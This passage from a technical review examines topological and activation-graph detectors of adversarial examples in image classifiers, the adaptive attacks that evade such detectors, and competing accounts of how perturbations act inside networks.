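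A later defense, k-winners-take-all, closely resembles the selection of heavy edges. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, 10% of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. Its designers wanted the resulting jumps to make gradients useless, and they reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. This reduced accuracy to 0.16%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the defense.

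The same averaging would be slow against a topological detector. It takes two million gradient evaluations per image, or about 23 days if each evaluation takes a second. But an attacker could use many machines, and a rougher average might be enough. The homology calculation would also slow the defender's own testing as much as it slows the attack.

### What happened to similar detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers in 2017 and evaded all of them. Five had added no robustness at all, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. For each detector they changed the loss function so that it rewarded inputs that fooled the classifier and also looked normal to the detector. They then measured how much larger the perturbation had to be, as a mean L2 norm:

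| Detector | Images | Classifier alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of activations in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation when random neurons are off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
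| Variation when random neurons are off | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The detector that read inner layers is a direct test of whether internal information protects a detector. It caught 99% of inputs from simple attacks. Against a C&W attack that wasn't adapted to the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with 28% false positives. The adaptive attack defeated it completely with perturbations that were 34% larger but still invisible to people.

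The density detector is even closer to the 2022 method. It adds up exponential similarities between an input's activations and those of stored training images. The one-class SVM does nearly the same, but with distances between persistence diagrams. On MNIST, the density detector offered some protection, because evading it required changes that people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against attacks that weren't adapted to it, because 80% of adversarial inputs had a higher density than the images they came from. Good results on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on harder images.

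Keeping the stored images secret didn't help much either. The attack on the density detector worked just as well when the attacker had only 5% of the training data and the defender used the other 95%. A defender using the 2022 detector could also try to keep the network's initial weights secret. These determine the list of under-optimized edges, so an attacker who had only the trained weights would have to guess that list. This might make evasion harder, but a defender shouldn't rely on it without testing it, since someone who downloads a network may be able to get its initial weights too.

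By 2020, most researchers were trying to attack their own defenses, but their attacks were often too weak. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they studied, although almost all of the original papers included adaptive attacks. One of the thirteen was a detector that adds random noise to an input and checks whether the logits shift unusually. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

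Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the standard attacks are detectable because PGD makes the network abnormally confident and C&W stops abnormally close to the decision boundary. They instead searched for inputs whose logits matched those of an ordinary clean image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these inputs when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. After they also accounted for the noise in the attack, the detector caught none.

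In a fixed network, an activation graph depends only on the sizes of the activations. If an adversarial input produced the same activations as a clean image of another class in every layer of the graph, their persistence diagrams would be identical, and no topological rule could separate them. The attacker wouldn't need a gradient of the diagram. An exact match is impossible when the graph includes the pixels, as it does for the LeNets. But the ResNet graphs cover only the last convolutional and linear layers, so an attacker would have fewer activations to match.

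Adversarial training may make matching harder. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that it is difficult to give an image the logits of another class in adversarially trained networks. A topological detector might therefore do better on such a network against an attacker who uses matching. The PGD experiments of Goibert and colleagues couldn't show this.

### What a robust detector would imply

The theorem that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2 gives another way to judge these claims. Tramèr compares it to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors must have valid messages far enough apart that a receiver can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid one. Similarly, the classifier searches near a rejected input for one that the detector accepts.

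Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε that rejects an input if the classifier labels any point within ε/2 of it differently. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two in distance and the computing time.

Both constructions assume unlimited computing time to process an input. A robust detector would imply a breakthrough only if slow classifiers are about as hard to make robust as fast ones. Tramèr thinks this is likely but doesn't prove it. The construction needs no extra training data, which seems to be what robust classifiers lack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the remaining errors come from failure to generalize to new images.

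Defenses with mathematical guarantees provide some support for the equivalence. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier kept 39% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector kept 37% at up to 8/255, almost exactly as the equivalence predicts.

The two rival detectors in the 2022 comparison, LID and Mahalanobis, do badly by this standard. LID's published results on MNIST would imply a classifier with at least 99% accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.1, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 72%. The Mahalanobis results on CIFAR-10 would imply 81% at 10/255, compared with 59%. The implied accuracies assume that results against fixed attacks would hold against the worst possible attack, which such experiments don't justify.

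Tramèr's lower bound on a detector's robust accuracy is 1 minus the sum of the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the classifier's error rate. For edge counting at κ = 20, these are 3.1%, 0% and 1.3%, so the bound is 95.6%. The average perturbation was 3.54. If the result held for every perturbation up to that size, it would imply a classifier with at least 95.6% robust accuracy at half that size, 1.77. The nearest comparison is the 72% at 2.1, a somewhat larger distance, so that would be surprising but not clearly impossible.

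An AUC alone gives no useful bound, so applying the theorem to the 2022 result requires an extra assumption. If the scores for clean and adversarial images form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.873 means that, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector rejects about 21% of clean images and misses about 21% of adversarial ones. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 on SVHN is then at least about 58%, minus the classifier's own mistakes. It could be higher, but it can't exceed 79% at this threshold because the detector rejects 21% of clean images. Even 79% would imply only a classifier with 79% robust accuracy at about 1.3/255, and the best CIFAR-10 classifiers kept 79% accuracy at three times that perturbation size. The theorem therefore gives no reason to call the 2022 result implausible, mainly because the result is modest.

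### What a sound test would measure

A sound test would attack the classifier and detector as one system. The defender first sets the alarm threshold using clean images, for example at a 1% false positive rate, which Carlini and Wagner recommend for reporting detection. For each perturbation limit ε, the tester then measures the share of images for which the attack finds an input within ε that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag.

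The same measurement on the classifier alone provides the baseline. If half of the attacks succeed at ε = 0.01 without the detector and at ε = 0.013 with it, the detector has increased the perturbation needed for that success rate by 30%. Without the baseline, a reader could attribute the classifier's own robustness to the detector.

Joint success should approach 100% as ε grows, because the attacker can eventually replace the image with a clean one from another class. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak. Tramèr cites an MNIST detector that reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks, with 20% false positives, at an L2 limit of 8.9. That limit is more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class, so a competent attack would have made the detector no better than chance.

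The tester should also vary the attack. Tramèr and colleagues recommend simple loss functions whose best value corresponds to a successful attack, enough steps and restarts, and gradient-free attacks when the loss is jagged. Gradient-free attacks are essential for testing the 2017 rules. For the 2022 detector, the tester should also try matching the activations of clean images, which avoids the homology calculation.

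A failed attack is only weak evidence that a defense works. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector that switches off random neurons, the detector caught 60% of their inputs. They found that their loss function was badly scaled, replaced it, and evaded the detector 98% of the time.

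## What perturbations change inside the network

The papers on topological detectors propose three explanations of what an adversarial perturbation does inside a network. In January 2019, Gebhart and Schrater argued that it moves information about the image's class into directions that neurons don't respond to. In the May 2019 revision, written with Hylton, they replaced this argument with the claim that the perturbation disturbs the paths that the original image activates. In 2022, Goibert and colleagues proposed that it spreads activity over weakly trained connections. All three explanations are based on activation graphs, but they differ on which edges matter.

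### Holes in what neurons respond to

A neuron responds to its inputs only through their weighted sum. If that sum is zero, the input activations lie in the neuron's null space, and all the edges out of the neuron have weight zero. Gebhart and Schrater call this a local hole. Any information the neuron would have carried must then reach the output through other neurons, which is guaranteed only if every layer gives different outputs for different inputs. Gebhart and Schrater conclude that holes tend to persist through later layers, and that an attacker can exploit them by moving the features that identify a class into null spaces.

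This can happen in the eight-edge network. The input (1, 3) makes 3x₁ − x₂ equal to zero, which switches off neuron a. Class p loses its main support, and q outscores it 2.55 to 0.85. But q already scores higher than p at (0.9, 2.2), where a still has half its original activation, so the attack can succeed without creating a hole.

Null spaces are also too common to explain much. A linear neuron with 784 inputs has 783 independent directions along which changing the input leaves its output the same, whether or not the network is robust. To silence neuron a, an attacker has to change 3x₁ − x₂, the one combination of inputs that affects its output.

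Gebhart and Schrater drew three predictions from the argument and wrote that their results confirmed them. As predicted, the average eigenvalue of the subgraphs fell under attack, but it measures edge weight per vertex, not fragmentation. They also expected the eigenvalue to vary more between adversarial inputs than between clean ones. It did in the two convolutional ReLU networks, but in the sigmoid network the standard deviation fell from 0.19 to between 0.15 and 0.17. Finally, they predicted more separate subgraphs, but their table of results doesn't include the number of subgraphs. They expected adversarial training and ResNet shortcuts to reduce the problem, but tested neither.

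*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea more useful by applying it to whole layers instead of single neurons. A layer's weight matrix amplifies some directions and almost erases others. The paper examines an attack whose only goal was to make a model's internal representations differ from the clean ones. In some feed-forward layers, the attack also shifted activations toward the ten directions that the layer suppresses most, but attention layers showed no such trend. In one model, attacks that targeted the suppressed directions damaged image descriptions more than attacks that targeted the amplified ones. This is some causal evidence that losing information can do damage, although a damaged description is a different failure from a confident wrong label.

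### Changes to the original image's paths

For the revision, Gebhart and colleagues compared the persistent subgraph of each adversarial input with that of the clean image it came from, and kept only the edges found only in the adversarial one. They then looked for those edges in the subgraphs of other clean images. If an attack turned a 1 into a 7 by activating the network's usual structure for a 7, the added edges should appear mainly in the subgraphs of clean 7s, and a heat map sorted by class should show blocks.

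They report that the added edges were not associated with any particular class. Most adversarial inputs added edges, and the share that did so was lowest, at 80%, in the AlexNet-style network for CIFAR-10. They conclude that a perturbation travels along the structure the original image activates and has its effect in the later layers.

The edge-difference test is weak evidence for that conclusion because it records only whether an edge is present. In the eight-edge network, the attack changes the winner by halving one neuron's activation, but it adds no edges because both inputs have all eight. The test also discards every edge that the original image shares with the target class, and Gebhart and colleagues found that classes share a lot of structure. On the digit images, many added edges may come from background pixels that are no longer black. Those edges would not be tied to a class, though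 this can't explain the CIFAR-10 result. The heat maps have no accompanying number or significance test, so a modest overlap with the target class could have gone unnoticed.

*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) found a closer link to classes. Perturbations promote some activations and suppress others, and this effect is strongly associated with the image regions that distinguish one class from another. This finding concerns image regions and the earlier one concerns edges in a graph, so they could both be true, but the association makes it hard to accept that perturbations have nothing to do with any class.

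The revision's noise test is more convincing than the January version's, which used much stronger noise. Gebhart and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each clean image until the noise had the same Euclidean norm as that image's adversarial perturbation. They compared how similar each altered image's subgraph was to the original's, and how many components and edges it had. Noise and attacks gave different distributions, most visibly in the larger network, so the direction of a change matters as well as its size. But noise this weak rarely changes the label, so the test can't show whether the differences are specific to attacks or occur whenever the label changes. A comparison with clean images close to the decision boundary would help.

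### Recovering the true class

The revision also tests whether the subgraphs still contain information about the true class. Gebhart and colleagues trained an SVM on the subgraphs of clean images. Its similarity measure compares which edges two subgraphs contain, giving more weight to heavy edges and to edges in long-lived components. They then gave it the subgraphs of 2,000 adversarial inputs. The table shows the percentage that each classifier got right:

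| Images | Activation function | Network, clean | SVM, clean | SVM, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 97.6 | 89.3 | 70.3 |
| MNIST | Sigmoid | 88.8 | 89.1 | 83.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ReLU | 90.0 | 89.3 | 80.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sigmoid | 80.2 | 80.0 | 73.3 |

The network itself scored 0% on the adversarial inputs, because the set contained only inputs that had fooled it. Gebhart and colleagues infer that class information survives across the network as a whole and that local disturbances cause the error.

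The recovery rates are inflated. For this test, the SVM trained on the full set of clean images, which apparently included the originals of the adversarial inputs. It could therefore classify an adversarial input correctly by matching it to the original in its training set. The January results suggest that it did, since attacked images shouldn't be easier to classify than clean ones. On Fashion-MNIST, for a network with two convolutional layers, the SVM classified 83.2% of held-out clean images correctly but about 96% of adversarial ones.

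A simpler reason to expect recovery is that an adversarial image looks like its original by design, so a classifier that used the raw pixels would probably recover the original class too. The activation graph includes the edges out of the pixels, so it contains this information too. Repeating the test with only the later layers would show whether information about the original class survives deeper in the network.

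The January version also reports how often the SVM predicted the same wrong class as the network. This was rare for C&W and PGD, between 0.7% and 16.7% of inputs, but the SVM made few errors of any kind on these inputs. If its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 11% of them would have matched the network's. The actual share was between 21% and 97% across the three gradient-based attacks, which cover eight combinations of network and dataset. Ordinary confusion between similar classes may explain part of this, but it suggests that attacks move the subgraph toward the class the network predicts, which the edge-difference test did not show.

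### Weakly trained edges

Goibert and colleagues note that a network can lose most of its connections after training and remain accurate. They infer that clean inputs depend on a small set of highway edges. Training doesn't remove the other connections, so they still have nonzero weights and an attack can send activity through them.

The inference has a gap because a network may not need a connection that it normally uses. In the eight-edge network, the edge b → p supplies more than a quarter of p's score, but p still has the highest score, 1.5 to 1.4, after that edge is removed.

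The detector has a higher AUC with under-optimized edges than with well-optimized ones, which is the most direct evidence offered that the attack works through the under-optimized edges. But this result shows only that those edges are more useful for detection. All the edges out of a neuron share its activation, so a weak edge can reveal a change that affects the output mainly through a strong one. In the small network, the under-optimized edge a → q loses half its weight, which a detector could pick up. But the attack shifts the balance between p and q by 1.03, and 0.87 of that comes through the well-optimized edges a → p and b → q.

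The same problem affects Goibert and colleagues' experiment on adversarially trained networks, from which they conclude that all types of adversarial inputs use under-optimized edges. The detector's success there shows only that it can still find a signal on those edges. They don't report how the detector would perform on the same networks if it used well-optimized edges instead.

A theoretical result about simpler networks provides better support. Melamed (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied training data that occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Standard training leaves the network with large gradients in directions perpendicular to the data, so small perturbations in those directions can change the answer. In the first layer, this happens because each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination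 of training inputs, so any part of the weights perpendicular to all the inputs keeps its random initial value. Starting from smaller weights or penalizing large weights made the trained network more robust.

In this case, leftover untrained weights are a cause of vulnerability. The result also contradicts a simple version of the holes argument, since the network is too sensitive in these directions rather than insensitive. It doesn't confirm the 2022 hypothesis as stated, because the untrained part belongs to a neuron's whole set of weights and may not show up in the magnitude increase of each individual connection.

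Another theoretical result shows that vulnerability doesn't require a division between strong and weak edges. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, random convolutional networks have adversarial inputs very close to ordinary ones. A single gradient step finds them. Before training, every connection has a magnitude increase of zero, so there are no highway edges. Trained networks could be vulnerable for additional reasons.

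### Counting paths and pruning them

Goibert and colleagues add a mathematical argument for removing under-optimized edges. They call a path from a pixel to an output score active if every edge on it has nonzero weight in the activation graph. For a ReLU network, their proposition states that

∂gₖ/∂xⱼ = Σ W(α),

where the sum covers the active paths α from pixel j to score k, and W(α) is the product of the trained weights along a path. This follows from the chain rule, because an active ReLU neuron passes a derivative on unchanged and an inactive one blocks it. In the eight-edge network, x₂ reaches p through a, with product −1 × 1.5 = −1.5, and through b, with product 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25. The derivative is therefore −1.25.

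Large derivatives allow small perturbations to change the scores, so Goibert and colleagues suggest that a network with fewer active paths should be more robust. The proposition doesn't prove this, because the products for different paths can have opposite signs and cancel. For example, removing b → p removes the path worth 0.25 and changes the derivative from −1.25 to −1.5, which is larger in magnitude.

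Derivatives are also only part of what determines robustness. Near the clean input (1, 2), the distance to the decision boundary is p's lead over q divided by the length of the lead's gradient:

| Edge removed | Lead | Gradient length | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.117 |
| b → p | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.017 |
| x₁ → b | 0.9 | 6.2 | 0.146 |

Both removed edges are under-optimized. Removing b → p reduces the perturbation an attacker needs to a seventh of its original size, although the gradient hardly changes. Removing x₁ → b increases the required perturbation by about 25%, although the gradient grows.

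To test the idea, Goibert and colleagues pruned the most under-optimized edges from a LeNet for MNIST and measured its accuracy under PGD. Removing about 67% of the edges looked best. This would fit a schedule that removes a fifth of the remaining edges in each of five rounds, since 0.8⁵ is about 33%. They write only that some pruning might help, and note that earlier research on sparsity and robustness had reached no clear conclusion.

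The pruning experiment is the only one of theirs that changes the edges instead of observing them, so it comes closest to testing a cause. But it lacks the necessary control, because a network with fewer connections may be more robust whichever ones it loses, and the pruning procedure also retrains those that remain. Pruning the same number of edges at random, and then the same number of well-optimized edges in a separate run, would show whether the choice of edges matters. The experiment should also include attacks other than PGD, in case pruning only makes gradients less useful to the attacker.

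### Where the accounts agree

The accounts agree most closely that adversarial activity spreads over more of the network. Gebhart and colleagues found more edges in most adversarial subgraphs, and Goibert and colleagues found more points in adversarial diagrams on MNIST. The objection about black backgrounds can be raised against both findings, except for Gebhart and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10.

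Newer evidence on photographs avoids that objection. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a layer's activations down into features, only a few of which should be active at once. In the last stage of the ResNet, clean images activated 126 features on average and PGD inputs 351. In the stage before that, the averages were 73 and 101. But inputs from the fast gradient sign method activated only 128 features in the last stage, so not all attacks cause a large increase there. An autoencoder may also produce extra active features for any unusual input, so noise of matching size would be a useful control here too.

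Gebhart and colleagues say that the extra activity follows the original image's dominant paths, while Goibert and colleagues say that it moves from the "highway" edges to edges that clean inputs barely use. Each group examined the edges that matter in its own account, so neither result refutes the other.

An observation about channels, the separate feature maps in a convolutional layer, favors the second account. According to *CIFS* (2021), adversarial inputs to an ordinary 18-layer ResNet amplify different channels in the second-to-last layer from the ones the network uses to make predictions on clean images. Adversarial training brought the two patterns closer together, but about 150 of the 512 channels still responded much more strongly to adversarial inputs. These differences are in neurons, though, and don't show how well training had optimized the connections into them.

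### Fragile features

Another widely held explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data instead of the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these fragile features, but a network learns them because they improve its accuracy. An attacker can then replace one class's features with another's.

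Their best-known experiment trains a new network on images that look mislabeled. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated it on CIFAR-10. They used PGD to push each training image toward a randomly chosen class and gave it that class as its label. A picture of a dog might carry an invisible perturbation toward "cat" and the label "cat". A network trained on these images classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When the target and label were instead the next class in a fixed order, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, the new network still reached 33.4%.

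The new network could learn this only if the perturbations contained information about their target classes. That is strong evidence against the claim that perturbations aren't associated with any class. It doesn't contradict the edge-difference data, because a perturbation can strengthen features of the target class without adding edges typical of that class.

Some adversarial inputs don't use such features. Crawford and colleagues also made perturbations that fooled one network but not others with the same design and different random starting weights. They call these inputs bugs. Training on them gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. To measure how common bugs are, they trained four more copies of a network. They counted an attack as a bug if it changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes.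 For an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful PGD inputs were bugs at a perturbation limit of 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

Goibert and colleagues' under-optimized-edge hypothesis is that useless parameters let an attacker move in directions unrelated to any class. They expect most PGD attacks on standard networks to work this way. The 2026 results suggest that this could be true of many weak attacks but very few strong ones, and the proportion may also differ between datasets and networks. A detector's results at different attack strengths may therefore reflect different mechanisms.

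Not all adversarial inputs lie away from the surface that natural data occupy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that earlier work found some on that surface, and that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial inputs exist.

### Interference between features

Superposition is the most developed recent explanation of how perturbations act inside the network. A layer with n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the network may need to represent many more than n features. It can do this by giving features directions that overlap slightly, so that activating one also slightly activates others. This interference stays small on natural images because they activate few features at once, but an attacker can choose many small changes whose interference adds up.

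Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They increased superposition by making the features rarer, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the ImageNet network, they could show only that an autoencoder reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more easily, which suggests less superposition. They could not change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

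Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a setting closer to a real classifier. In a small linear network, they derived the best perturbation from the overlaps between class directions, and the perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. When the network had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input.

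They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and forced the information through a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. With two neurons in the narrow layer, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten, one for each class, it was only 0.16. Ordinary training can create a similar bottleneck. Without the narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights (weight decay) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

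These side effects may explain the scattered edges in the 2019 revision. If an attack on one class disturbs several others through interference, the added edges needn't resemble the structure of any one class. Perturbations could still contain information about the target, as the relabeling experiment requires. But Stevinson and colleagues show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and the low correlation with ten neurons means superposition may matter little in some ordinary classifiers.

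### Testing whether a path causes the error

Testing whether a set of edges causes a misclassification requires changing those edges and seeing whether the label changes. Research on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation, already does this. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes how to find the edges in a vision transformer that carry a typographic attack, in which someone adds misleading text to an image. The method estimates how the attack shifts activations and then intervenes only on those edges. The same kind of test would apply to small perturbations, although they are much subtler than visible text.

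*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares two circuits for a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, one chosen by testing samples and one guaranteed to hold under perturbation. They share three filters in the first layer, but the guaranteed circuit has one more, which responds strongly to the part of the image that the perturbation affects most. So a circuit that looks complete on sampled inputs can leave out a component that reacts to an attack, although one picture can't show how often this happens.

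One could test the under-optimized-edge hypothesis by running the network on an adversarial input, restoring the contributions of the under-optimized edges to their clean values, and checking whether the correct label returns. For comparison, one could restore the same number of well-optimized edges instead. In the last layer of the eight-edge network, restoring the two under-optimized edges leaves q ahead of p by 1.52 to 1.35, while restoring the two well-optimized edges returns the lead to p, by 2.14 to 1.60. If a trained network behaved the same way, its under-optimized edges could be used to detect the attack but would not be the cause of the error.
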